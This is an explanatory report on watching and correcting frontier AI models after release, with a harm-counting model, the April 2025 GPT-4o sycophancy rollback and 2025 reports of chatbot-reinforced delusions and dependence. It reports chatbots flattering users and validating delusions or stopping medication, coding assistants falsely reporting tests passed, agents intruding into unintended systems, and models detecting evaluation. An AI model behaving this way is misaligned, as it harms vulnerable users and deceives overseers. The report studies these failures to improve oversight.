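# Which harms from frontier AI can be observed and corrected after release

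## What it means to watch and correct an AI model after release

Post-release monitoring, which most of the literature calls post-deployment monitoring, means collecting information about an AI model while people use it and acting on the findings. Other industries have long done something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population after approving them, and transport safety boards investigate crashes. The practice is still new for AI. One practical question is how much a provider (the company that develops a model and offers it to users) still needs to prove before release if it watches its model closely and repairs faults quickly.

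### Frontier models and the routes to their users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Developers train the model rather than programming its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it reproduces the patterns in an enormous body of data. Developers then refine the model with further training on examples and feedback. Nobody can reliably predict from the weights how the model will answer a given request, so people find faults mostly by using it.

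The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, filters for harmful content, web access and links to other applications. A provider can sometimes stop a harmful behaviour by changing a filter or an instruction in the system, without changing the model.

A model is released when people outside the provider can use it. Many people use one through a chat app. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes how people who use the language app Duolingo Max interact with GPT-4, and how Microsoft runs a model from the company Mistral on its own servers for other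 developers to build on. In all these cases, some company runs the model and could in principle see what passes through it. But if a model's weights are published, anyone can download it, run it on private hardware and alter it without the provider's knowledge, and the provider cannot recall it.

A developer may also release different versions of one model to different users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safety measures around abilities that could be used for good or harm. Mythos lacks those measures, and Anthropic provides it only to organisations it has approved.

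### Change after release

Developers can keep changing a model after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 10 February 2026, it changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant's answers in both ChatGPT and the API without renaming the model. Three days later, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it in the API. Developers also change safeguards. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 as the successor to its June model, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

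A provider can change how a model behaves without changing its weights by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider's software places before every conversation. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about events after the model's training data ends, including Anthropic's suspension of access to two models that June under US export controls. In September Willison noticed a new paragraph on illegal drugs in the prompt for Fable 5.1. He also concluded, partly from the model's own description of its instructions, that Anthropic leaves important parts of the prompt unpublished.

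The tools available to a model also change after release. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began rolling out GPT-6.1 Terra account by account on 26 October 2026, and a day later let users connect their iCloud mail and calendars to ChatGPT. Two customers on the same plan could therefore have had different models that week. These changes limit what a safety test can establish, because its result describes only the model version and tools the tester had. For example, a model with access to someone's mailbox poses different risks from the same model when it can only answer questions.

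### Evidence before release and evidence after it

Premarket assurance is evidence, demanded before release, that a model is safe enough. For frontier models, it consists mainly of test suites (fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers), expert probing (attempts by specialists to draw out harmful behaviour), and controlled trials that compare how people fare with and without the model. Post-release evidence is what people learn about a model's harms from its real use, through user complaints, the provider's logs, incident reports, academic research and court cases.

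Only premarket assurance comes before the first injury, so it is indispensable where even one failure would be unacceptable. Its weakness is that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, the same request can produce different answers on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that capability tests measure what a model can do, which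 is only one component of risk, and that small differences in the wording of a prompt can change the results substantially. More realistic studies need many qualified participants, so they are slow and expensive.

Evidence gathered after release comes from uses that testers failed to imagine, but it necessarily arrives late and is incomplete. Public incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, so, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they may hold the events that drew the most attention and miss more probable or more severe ones. Researchers and legislators disagree about how far such evidence should replace approval before release.

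### From noticing a harm to checking the fix

Correcting a model after release takes five steps. Someone notices the harm, someone reports it to a person who can act, an investigator traces the cause, the provider makes a fix, and someone checks that the fix worked.

Suppose a manufacturer changes the plastic in an electric kettle's lid latch, and after some months of steam the latch gives way and spills boiling water. Correcting the fault takes five steps, and any of them can fail. An owner who scalds her hand may blame her own clumsiness and never call the company's excellent complaints line. If she blames the kettle, she may throw it out and buy another brand. If she complains, the staff may file her letter with those about faulty switches, because the form doesn't ask for a batch number. If they trace the fault to the latch, the company still has to make a new part and find the owners,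 many of whom paid cash in a supermarket. And if it posts out new latches and closes the case, nobody learns that the replacement softens too. A failure at any step wastes good work at the others. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the company would carry only about a third of its faults (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) through to a checked repair.

OpenAI went through most of this sequence in April 2025 and published an account with dates. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version was more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before release, the update had scored well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison trial seemed to like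 it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and launched the update because of the positive results.

OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday they began a rollback, replacing the new version with an earlier one, which took about 24 hours. Their early assessment was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The account has the least evidence on whether the rollback worked. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but it gave no measurement of the model's flattery before and after the rollback.

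Five days from rollout to repair is close to the best case. The fault was visible in ordinary conversations, OpenAI ran the model on its own service, and it had a known earlier version to restore. Other cases lack one or more of these advantages, and the usual means of finding and correcting faults are weaker than this episode might suggest.

Automated monitors don't notice every problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Companies already monitored these production services, so the share that software misses may well be higher for harms that unfold in a user's private life.

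Incident reporting is also incomplete. The European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but it defines them by harm that has already happened. This leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. According to Rao and colleagues, participants at workshops that the US standards institute held in 2025 complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

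It can also be unclear when an incident ended. The European Commission's draft reporting form asks for an "end date" without formally defining it, so a company could enter the day it repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. In the kettle example, these would be the day the company posted out the latch and the day the scalds stopped.

### Who holds the information

Noticing and tracing harms both depend on data, and no single party has all of it. In *Safe beyond sale*, a June 2024 essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop sorted what can be learned after release into three kinds. In October, Stein and colleagues developed the scheme and added examples of data that governments could request.

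| Kind of information | Question | Who usually holds it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | Who uses the model, and where? | Hosts, the companies whose machines run the model | Volume of requests by industry or region |
| Application use | How do people use it? | Developers of the applications | Purpose of requests, degree of tool use, chat logs shared with consent |
| Incidents and impacts | Which harms follow? | Outside observers, including affected people and researchers | Incident reports, surveys, employment figures |

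A single company can occupy several of these positions. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and provides the application, so it sees both how much people use the product and what they use it for. More often, this information is split among several parties. When a recruiter uses an AI product to screen job applications, the host sees the volume of requests and the product's developer sees the screening. An applicant whom the software marks down because of her name sees only a rejection, and may never learn that AI was involved. No one involved can detect the discrimination alone, which is why Stein and colleagues argue for "interconnected" monitoring, in which governments link the three kinds of data to one another and to specific remedies. Privacy and commercial secrecy make this difficult, since users and business customers expect hosts not to read their traffic. Monitoring is hardest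 for models with open weights, because thousands of people can run them on their own hardware without a central host that could supply usage data.

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues kept the three kinds of data, assessed how well each works in practice, and found all of them patchy. Researchers often have to reconstruct integration data from surveys, public registries and voluntary disclosures, although Anthropic and OpenAI have released some anonymised usage statistics. Application developers keep logs and collect feedback inconsistently, with no common standard. Incident databases are incompatible with one another, and nobody has to contribute to them. The review also covers model forensics, which are techniques for tracing an output to its source, such as watermarks (hidden patterns in generated content) and metadata on time and device. The open problems it lists include how to combine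 the three kinds of data to correct earlier estimates of risk, and how to get companies to monitor thoroughly while monitoring remains largely voluntary.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on openness, introduced seven indicators on monitoring after release, including incident reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. But these indicators measure disclosure, and a company could disclose its procedures fully and still miss most harms.

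### The main classes of harm

Harms differ in whether anyone is in a position to notice them, how long noticing takes, whether investigators can trace them to a model, and whether anyone can undo them. Different harms therefore make different steps of monitoring and correction difficult.

Acute chatbot harms, such as a model reinforcing a user's delusion or encouraging self-harm, can be terrible, but a relative or a doctor may notice them. Few users are likely to file a complaint about slow effects, which build up over months across many people and produce no event to report. For example, early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of people who use AI companion apps show increased loneliness.

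Coding assistants, which write and test software for their users, can give false accounts of their own work, for instance by reporting that a test passed when it never ran. The user often has the evidence to check this but may not look at it. AI agents are models connected to tools that let them act over many steps with little supervision. An agent can break into computer systems that its operator never meant it to touch, which may belong to an organisation that has never used the model.

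Misuse is different because the user intends the harm and has strong reasons to hide how it happened. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

The remaining class of harm is irreversible catastrophe. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A provider can withdraw a model within a day, as OpenAI did with its flattering model, but that would not stop an epidemic the model had already helped cause.

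## Four questions for sorting a harm, and the damage done before it is fixed

Four properties of a harm determine whether a provider can leave it to be corrected after release. Detection delay is the time between when the harm first occurs and when someone able to act learns of it. Visibility is whether anyone, such as a user, victim, relative, doctor or provider, can notice and report the harm. Attributability is whether an investigator can trace the harm to AI, and then to a particular model and version. Reversibility is whether the provider can remove the fault from the model and, separately, whether anyone can repair the damage already done.

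Each property becomes a question that can be answered with a length of time. A rough estimate is usually enough, since a decision seldom depends on whether something takes three days or five.

| Property | Question | Days | Months | Years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | How long does the harm go on before someone able to act knows? | An assistant deletes a customer's files | A chatbot misstates a tax rule that people apply once a year | Users slowly lose a skill | Rejected job applicants never suspect the screening software |
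| Visibility | When could somebody first notice? | The user sees it on the screen | A relative notices a change in the user | Only a comparison of large groups reveals it | Nobody sees both the cause and the injury |
| Attributability | How long would it take to find the model responsible? | The provider's logs show the conversation and the version | A court has to order a company to hand over its records | Researchers have to compare users with non-users | Someone ran an altered copy at home and kept no records |
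| Reversibility | How long until the fault is gone and the injured person has recovered? | The provider restores an old version and refunds a payment | The provider retrains the model, and a patient recovers from a wrong dose | A user rebuilds a career or a marriage | Someone has died, or copies of the model are beyond recall |

Detection delay is measured from the first injury, but official reporting deadlines tend to run from a later point. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, requires signatories to report a death within 10 days of becoming aware that their model played a part in it. A company that learns of its model's role eighteen months after a death and reports it nine days later has met the deadline. If a search of old records quickly turns up earlier cases, the estimated delay was probably too short.

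People can easily overrate visibility because a fault can be in plain view when the injury is not. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that the mole on his arm is harmless, he can read the answer but can't tell that it is wrong. A year later a doctor recognises the injury but knows nothing about the chat. A jump in complaints after a newspaper story, when the company hasn't changed the model, is one sign that people have overrated visibility. Some of the new reports will be mistaken, but others will come from people who had the problem all along and didn't know it was worth reporting.

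Users can often spot a fault but are poor at identifying which version caused it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and some 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Users detected flattery by giving the chatbot bad business ideas, posing as somebody else, and asking Claude or Gemini the same question. Some also compared releases. One recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that later ones were too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's withdrawal of an April version for flattery. If complaints continue at the same rate after a provider removes the version blamed for a fault, that version was probably not the cause.

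Company policy already takes reversibility into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely and will not release without safeguards. One of its five criteria is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or that no feasible measure could remedy it. But the framework also requires the harm to be severe, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This excludes a single death, which is just as irreversible. The European code has a different weakness. It counts an incident as resolved once the company has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible", so a company can fix the model and close the case while injured people are still getting worse.

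How much each answer matters depends on the others. A long detection delay does little damage if the company can refund every customer, but a great deal if the injury is permanent. The damage also depends on how many people the fault reaches during the delay, which a short calculation can roughly estimate.

### How many people a fault harms before the fix

Suppose a fault harms *h* people a day, a share *q* of them report it, and the company starts to investigate once it has *k* reports. The company receives *hq* reports a day, so it starts to investigate after *k*/(*hq*) days. By then the fault has harmed *h* × *k*/(*hq*) = *k*/*q* people, regardless of *h*.

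So the number of people harmed before the alarm does not depend on how many the fault harms each day. A fault that harms ten times as many people a day sets off the alarm in a tenth of the time. The daily rate matters after the alarm, because the fault keeps harming *h* people a day while the company traces and repairs it. If that takes *r* days, the total number of people harmed is *k*/*q* + *hr*.

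If a fault in a chatbot with 10 million daily users harms one in 100,000 of them each day, it harms 100 people a day. If 5% of those people report it, the company gets five reports a day, and an alarm set at 20 reports goes off after four days, when 400 people have been harmed. If the company then takes two days to trace the fault and one to fix it, the total reaches 700. If only 0.1% report it, the company gets one report every ten days, the alarm goes off after 200 days, and the total reaches 20,300.

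| Daily users | Share reporting | Days to the alarm | Harmed before the alarm | Harmed during tracing and repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 40 | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| 10 million | 5% | 4 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| 100 million | 5% | 0.4 | 400 | 3,000 | 3,400 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 200 | 20,000 | 300 | 20,300 |

Whether to invest in faster repair or more reporting differs from row to row. With 100 million users and 5% reporting, cutting tracing and repair from three days to one spares 2,000 people, while doubling the share who report spares only 200. When 0.1% report, an instant repair would spare 300 people out of 20,300, and doubling the reporting share would spare 10,000. For harms that people rarely report, the fast rollbacks a provider advertises are therefore the part of its response that matters least.

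Medical reporting often does no better than a 5% share, even with trained observers and established forms. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that doctors and patients report only 5 to 10% of adverse drug reactions. Even severe reactions can go unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The share also varies widely from place to place. One Australian centre had filed reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots, which people mostly use without a doctor present.

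Reports are also more useful when they are pooled. If the people who report a fault divide evenly among four organisations that don't share reports, the fault harms about 1,600 people before any one organisation receives 20 reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a system that would gather individual users' experiences of an AI product in one place, modelled on the American reporting systems for vaccines and aviation safety. At present even specialists can be unsure where to send a report. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues summarised did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

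### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation assumes that the fault harms people at a constant rate, that each person decides independently whether to report, and that no similar cases occur for other reasons.

The result roughly holds even if the rate changes. If use of the product grows, the alarm comes sooner, but the fault has still harmed about *k*/*q* people by then. Growing use does make the count harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares harms between two periods and adjusts for how much people used the systems in each. In its case study of conversational AI and self-harm, the estimated number of incidents rose, but use rose faster, so the risk per use fell. From the number of reports alone, a company would have concluded that its product was becoming more dangerous. But if it tracked only the risk per use, it could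 overlook a growing number of injured people.

Detection also depends on how the company sets its alarm. If it acts only when it receives 20 reports in one week, the fault that 5% report will produce about 35 and set off the alarm. If only 0.1% report it, the weekly count will average less than one, and the company will almost certainly never act.

The estimate assumes that people decide independently whether to report. When they do, the number harmed by the time the twentieth report arrives varies around 400 with a standard deviation of about 87, which is tolerable. But people copy one another. Twenty complaints about a single viral screenshot are evidence of one case, and a news story can raise the reporting share for everybody at once. Drug monitors face the same problem. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention, the severity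 of the reaction and the newness of the drug among the factors that affect how often people report, and adds that nobody can separate their effects.

Background cases are the most serious difficulty. Some people who use chatbots will have a mental health crisis, lose money or quarrel with their families for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and some of them will complain. Suppose the company gets 50 such complaints a day. Over *T* days, their total varies by about √(50*T*). With 5% reporting, the fault adds 5*T* reports over the same period. If the company acts only when the excess in complaints is three times the normal variation, it must wait until 5*T* = 3√(50*T*), which takes 18 days. By then the fault has harmed 1,800 people instead of 400. With 0.1% reporting, the wait is 45,000 days, or about 123 years.

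With *b* unrelated reports a day, the number harmed before detection becomes 9*b*/(*hq*²). The rate no longer cancels, so a rarer fault harms more people before anyone can distinguish it from the background. Halving the reporting share quadruples the number harmed. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the company knows its normal level of complaints exactly.

The formula also leaves out the delay before an injury shows. If that delay is 30 days, the fault harms 100 people a day during that time, which adds 3,000 to the original total of 700.

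### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Few harms get answers to the four questions as favourable as those for the flattery in OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days. The flattery came from training. OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI believed that the update's changes, including a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

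Several changes that look harmless can combine badly. In an example with invented numbers, the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If both signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. It scores higher whenever signals of the thumbs type carry more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each shifted a fifth of the weight to such signals would therefore pass if engineers tested them separately, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead.

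The test results before release looked good because none of the tests measured flattery. The fixed question sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The company also ran an A/B test, a trial with a small group of users, in which it compared ratings, preferences and usage. These data came from real use, but the ratings came from the same thumbs buttons that had helped to train the model, so an update trained partly to earn thumbs-up could be expected to earn them whether or not its answers had improved.

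*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds detail from current and former employees. The version that won the A/B test, which staff called HH, made people more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, the company had correctly identified the problem before release and set it aside because the metrics looked better.

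Detection took about three days after release, from the start of the rollout on Thursday to the company's decision on Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Chief executive Sam Altman had already conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The fault was easy to see because it appeared on every user's screen, users remembered how ChatGPT used to talk, and anyone could post a screenshot. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes one screenshot that appeared to show the chatbot telling a user it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair.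 If one in a million of them had complained, OpenAI would have had 500 complaints. In the formula, the number of people harmed before the alarm is therefore almost negligible, and nearly all the damage comes from the days spent deciding and repairing.

Attribution was just as easy, because one company trained and ran the model and knew when it had changed, and the complaints began with the change. The fault was also quick to remove. The rollback took a day only because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to follow that day. Sunday night's change to the system prompt would probably not have been enough alone. The Decoder quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, as saying that training had put the flattery into the model's weights, where instructions alone could not undo it. Most faults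 would need some other tool, because few providers have a sound earlier version to restore for every problem.

It is doubtful that OpenAI had a sound version to restore. The one it went back to, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Altman's admission that weekend covered "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the versions he meant. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An earlier sign of the problem came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Counting from those emails, the rollback took more than a month. The next default model that the reporters describe as less validating was GPT-5, in August. OpenAI took about five days to remove the most blatant flattery, but the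 milder kind lasted for months.

The effects of the flattery on users were much harder to see. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. It learned through slower routes about the delusions that some users developed in 2025. The weekend's complaints were about an annoying chatbot, and they do not show how many people had stopped taking medicine, quarrelled with a spouse or put savings into a bad idea.

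Recognising flattery does not seem to protect people from it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. People saw either no banner above the chat, a label saying that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence on the damage this can do to relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective and say they were less likely to return. But neither reliably changed how convinced people were that they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

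Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment tested the warnings and not the flattery. The evidence that flattery affects people's willingness to make amends comes from earlier experiments. The results also don't rule out a small benefit from the warnings, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt. A banner is a weaker warning than noticing the flattery oneself, as ChatGPT's users did that April. Even so, the people who distrusted the chatbot went away about as sure of themselves as everyone else, and none of them would have had a reason to file a complaint about that.

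User ratings can even favour harmful conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which people appeared to have taken on false beliefs because of the chatbot received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when people had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it. Ratings reflect regret but not false beliefs, because people who still hold those beliefs don't know they are false. The classifier makes mistakes, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. But if the pattern holds more widely, a company that waits for bad ratings will find the harms that users already recognise, and training on good ratings may make unrecognised harms more common.

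## How chatbot-reinforced delusions and emotional dependence came to light in 2025

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but outsiders took months to piece together the effects of long, agreeable conversations on some users. Over weeks of chatting, some people came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, had chosen them for a mission, or had made a great scientific discovery with them. Others became so attached to a chatbot that they mourned when the company replaced it. Journalists called the delusions "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and a delusion is a belief that persists despite conflicting evidence. The journalists' term is not a diagnosis, and some researchers speak of AI delusions instead.

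In August 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, of Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested that chatbots might trigger or sustain delusions in people prone to psychosis. He later conceded in an editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, that this had been speculation. In the mechanism he proposed, a user mentions a slightly odd idea, the chatbot agrees, the user takes the idea further, and the chatbot agrees again. For the editorial he opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be in an elated, overactive state. The chatbot drafted a flirtatious text to a waitress from a family dinner and a sales pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. Østergaard admits that he may have led the chatbot on, and one conversation proves little, but a provider could have run the same test in an afternoon before release.

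### Relatives and reporters, March to August 2025

The warnings of 2025 began in March, the same month the admiring emails reached Altman. A woman in her fifties in Utah wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Gizmodo obtained her complaint and six others through a freedom of information request and published them in *This Was Trauma by Simulation*. It could not verify them because the regulator had removed the names. Her complaint gave the regulator a specific report of this harm a month before the April update.

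According to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, launched a support group called the Human Line Project at the end of March, while a family member was still in hospital after a breakdown. Futurism dates the founding to the summer. The group started as a handful of people talking on Reddit and had about 200 members by January 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). Some were recovering from their own delusions, and others were friends and relatives of people who had them.

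The wider public heard about the problem from a Reddit thread titled "ChatGPT-induced psychosis", in which people described what was happening to those close to them. Rolling Stone reported on the thread, and FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quoted its article by 7 May. A teacher said her partner of seven years had changed within four or five weeks. He first used ChatGPT to organise his day, then cried as he read her its messages, which called him a "spiral starchild". Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* described other families whose relatives believed that a sentient AI had given them a sacred mission.

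People who live with a chatbot user are well placed to notice a change in behaviour, but they seldom see the conversations that could explain it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of confusion, bizarre behaviour and no sleep. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a fast pulse, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness. Without the phone, they might have had no reason to ask about a chatbot.

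Reporters connected these private stories. Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) gathered accounts from several families, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, filed the article as an incident. By late June, Futurism was reporting that doctors had committed some people to psychiatric care against their will. According to Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'*, Futurism asked OpenAI what relatives should do in such a case and got no answer.

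In August, about five months after the complaint from Utah, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations and were less reliable in long conversations. Publicity about individual users seems to have mattered. Allan Brooks, who now helps moderate the support group, became one of the best-known cases, and OpenAI later announced changes to help ChatGPT "better detect signs of mental or emotional distress", according to Fortune (2025).

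### The protests over GPT-4o

Users who depend emotionally on a chatbot have no reason to complain while it is available. This dependence became visible in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. Users protested so strongly that the company soon restored GPT-4o, and it did not permanently remove the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured the reaction on Reddit. It draws on 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI and sorted them by type. Roughly 8,500 expressed grief at losing an AI companion or its personality. These posts surged in August 2025 and again in February 2026, and each surge was visible within days. Smaller surges came when Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters,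 restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and retired older models in the spring of 2026.

The number of posts is a poor guide to the number of dependent people. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than the public, and more than half of the grief posts came from three forums. The posts also ranged from grief to ordinary annoyance at a product that users thought had got worse. One user thanked the model for six months of companionship and described the loss as a bereavement. Another did not want an "AI friend" but missed the old model's tone, and resented being called delusional for saying so.

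Even so, the withdrawal gave OpenAI information that it had not received through complaints forms. Because it happened on a known date, it was clear what users were reacting to. But the company learned how attached people were by taking away the model they were attached to, which is a harmful way to find out. Rowe and colleagues relay proposals for gentler endings, including advance notice, a gradual wind-down and chat histories that users can export. Experiments with comparison groups are needed to tell whether chatbots create such attachment or mostly attract people who were already lonely.

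### OpenAI's estimates and the lawsuits

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how common three kinds of worrying conversation were among active users in a given week. Clinicians had helped OpenAI define the three kinds. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund, so even a small percentage of them was a large number of people.

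| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some users more than once. The estimates are also fragile because a detector of rare events produces many false alarms. If the method wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users, it would produce an estimate of 0.07% even if no user had psychosis or mania. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its method to a medical test for a rare disease. The method can also miss people whose messages don't reveal their delusions.

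The figures describe users in distress, and any population of 800 million includes many distressed people whom ChatGPT has not harmed. The same measurement from before and after a change in the model, such as the April update, would help estimate ChatGPT's contribution, but OpenAI published only one estimate for each category. When it compared the models' answers in difficult mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the newest GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed in their ratings of the same answer only 71 to 77% of the time. This improvement is encouraging, but the comparison does not measure any change in how many users became ill.

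By then the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, a Character.AI user, and Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user, had received wide coverage. In November, seven families sued OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In December, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". In February 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn his son into a delusional world and coached him through suicide. A court case can establish in detail what a chatbot told one person, which surveys cannot do. But it comes after serious harm has occurred, and the claims in a complaint are one side's account until a court tests them.

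The reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Their count is far below OpenAI's figure of 560,000 because they counted people whose stories they could trace, while OpenAI estimated how many conversations looked alarming. The number of people ChatGPT made ill probably lies between the two figures, but neither method can determine it.

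### Why the person harmed is often a poor reporter

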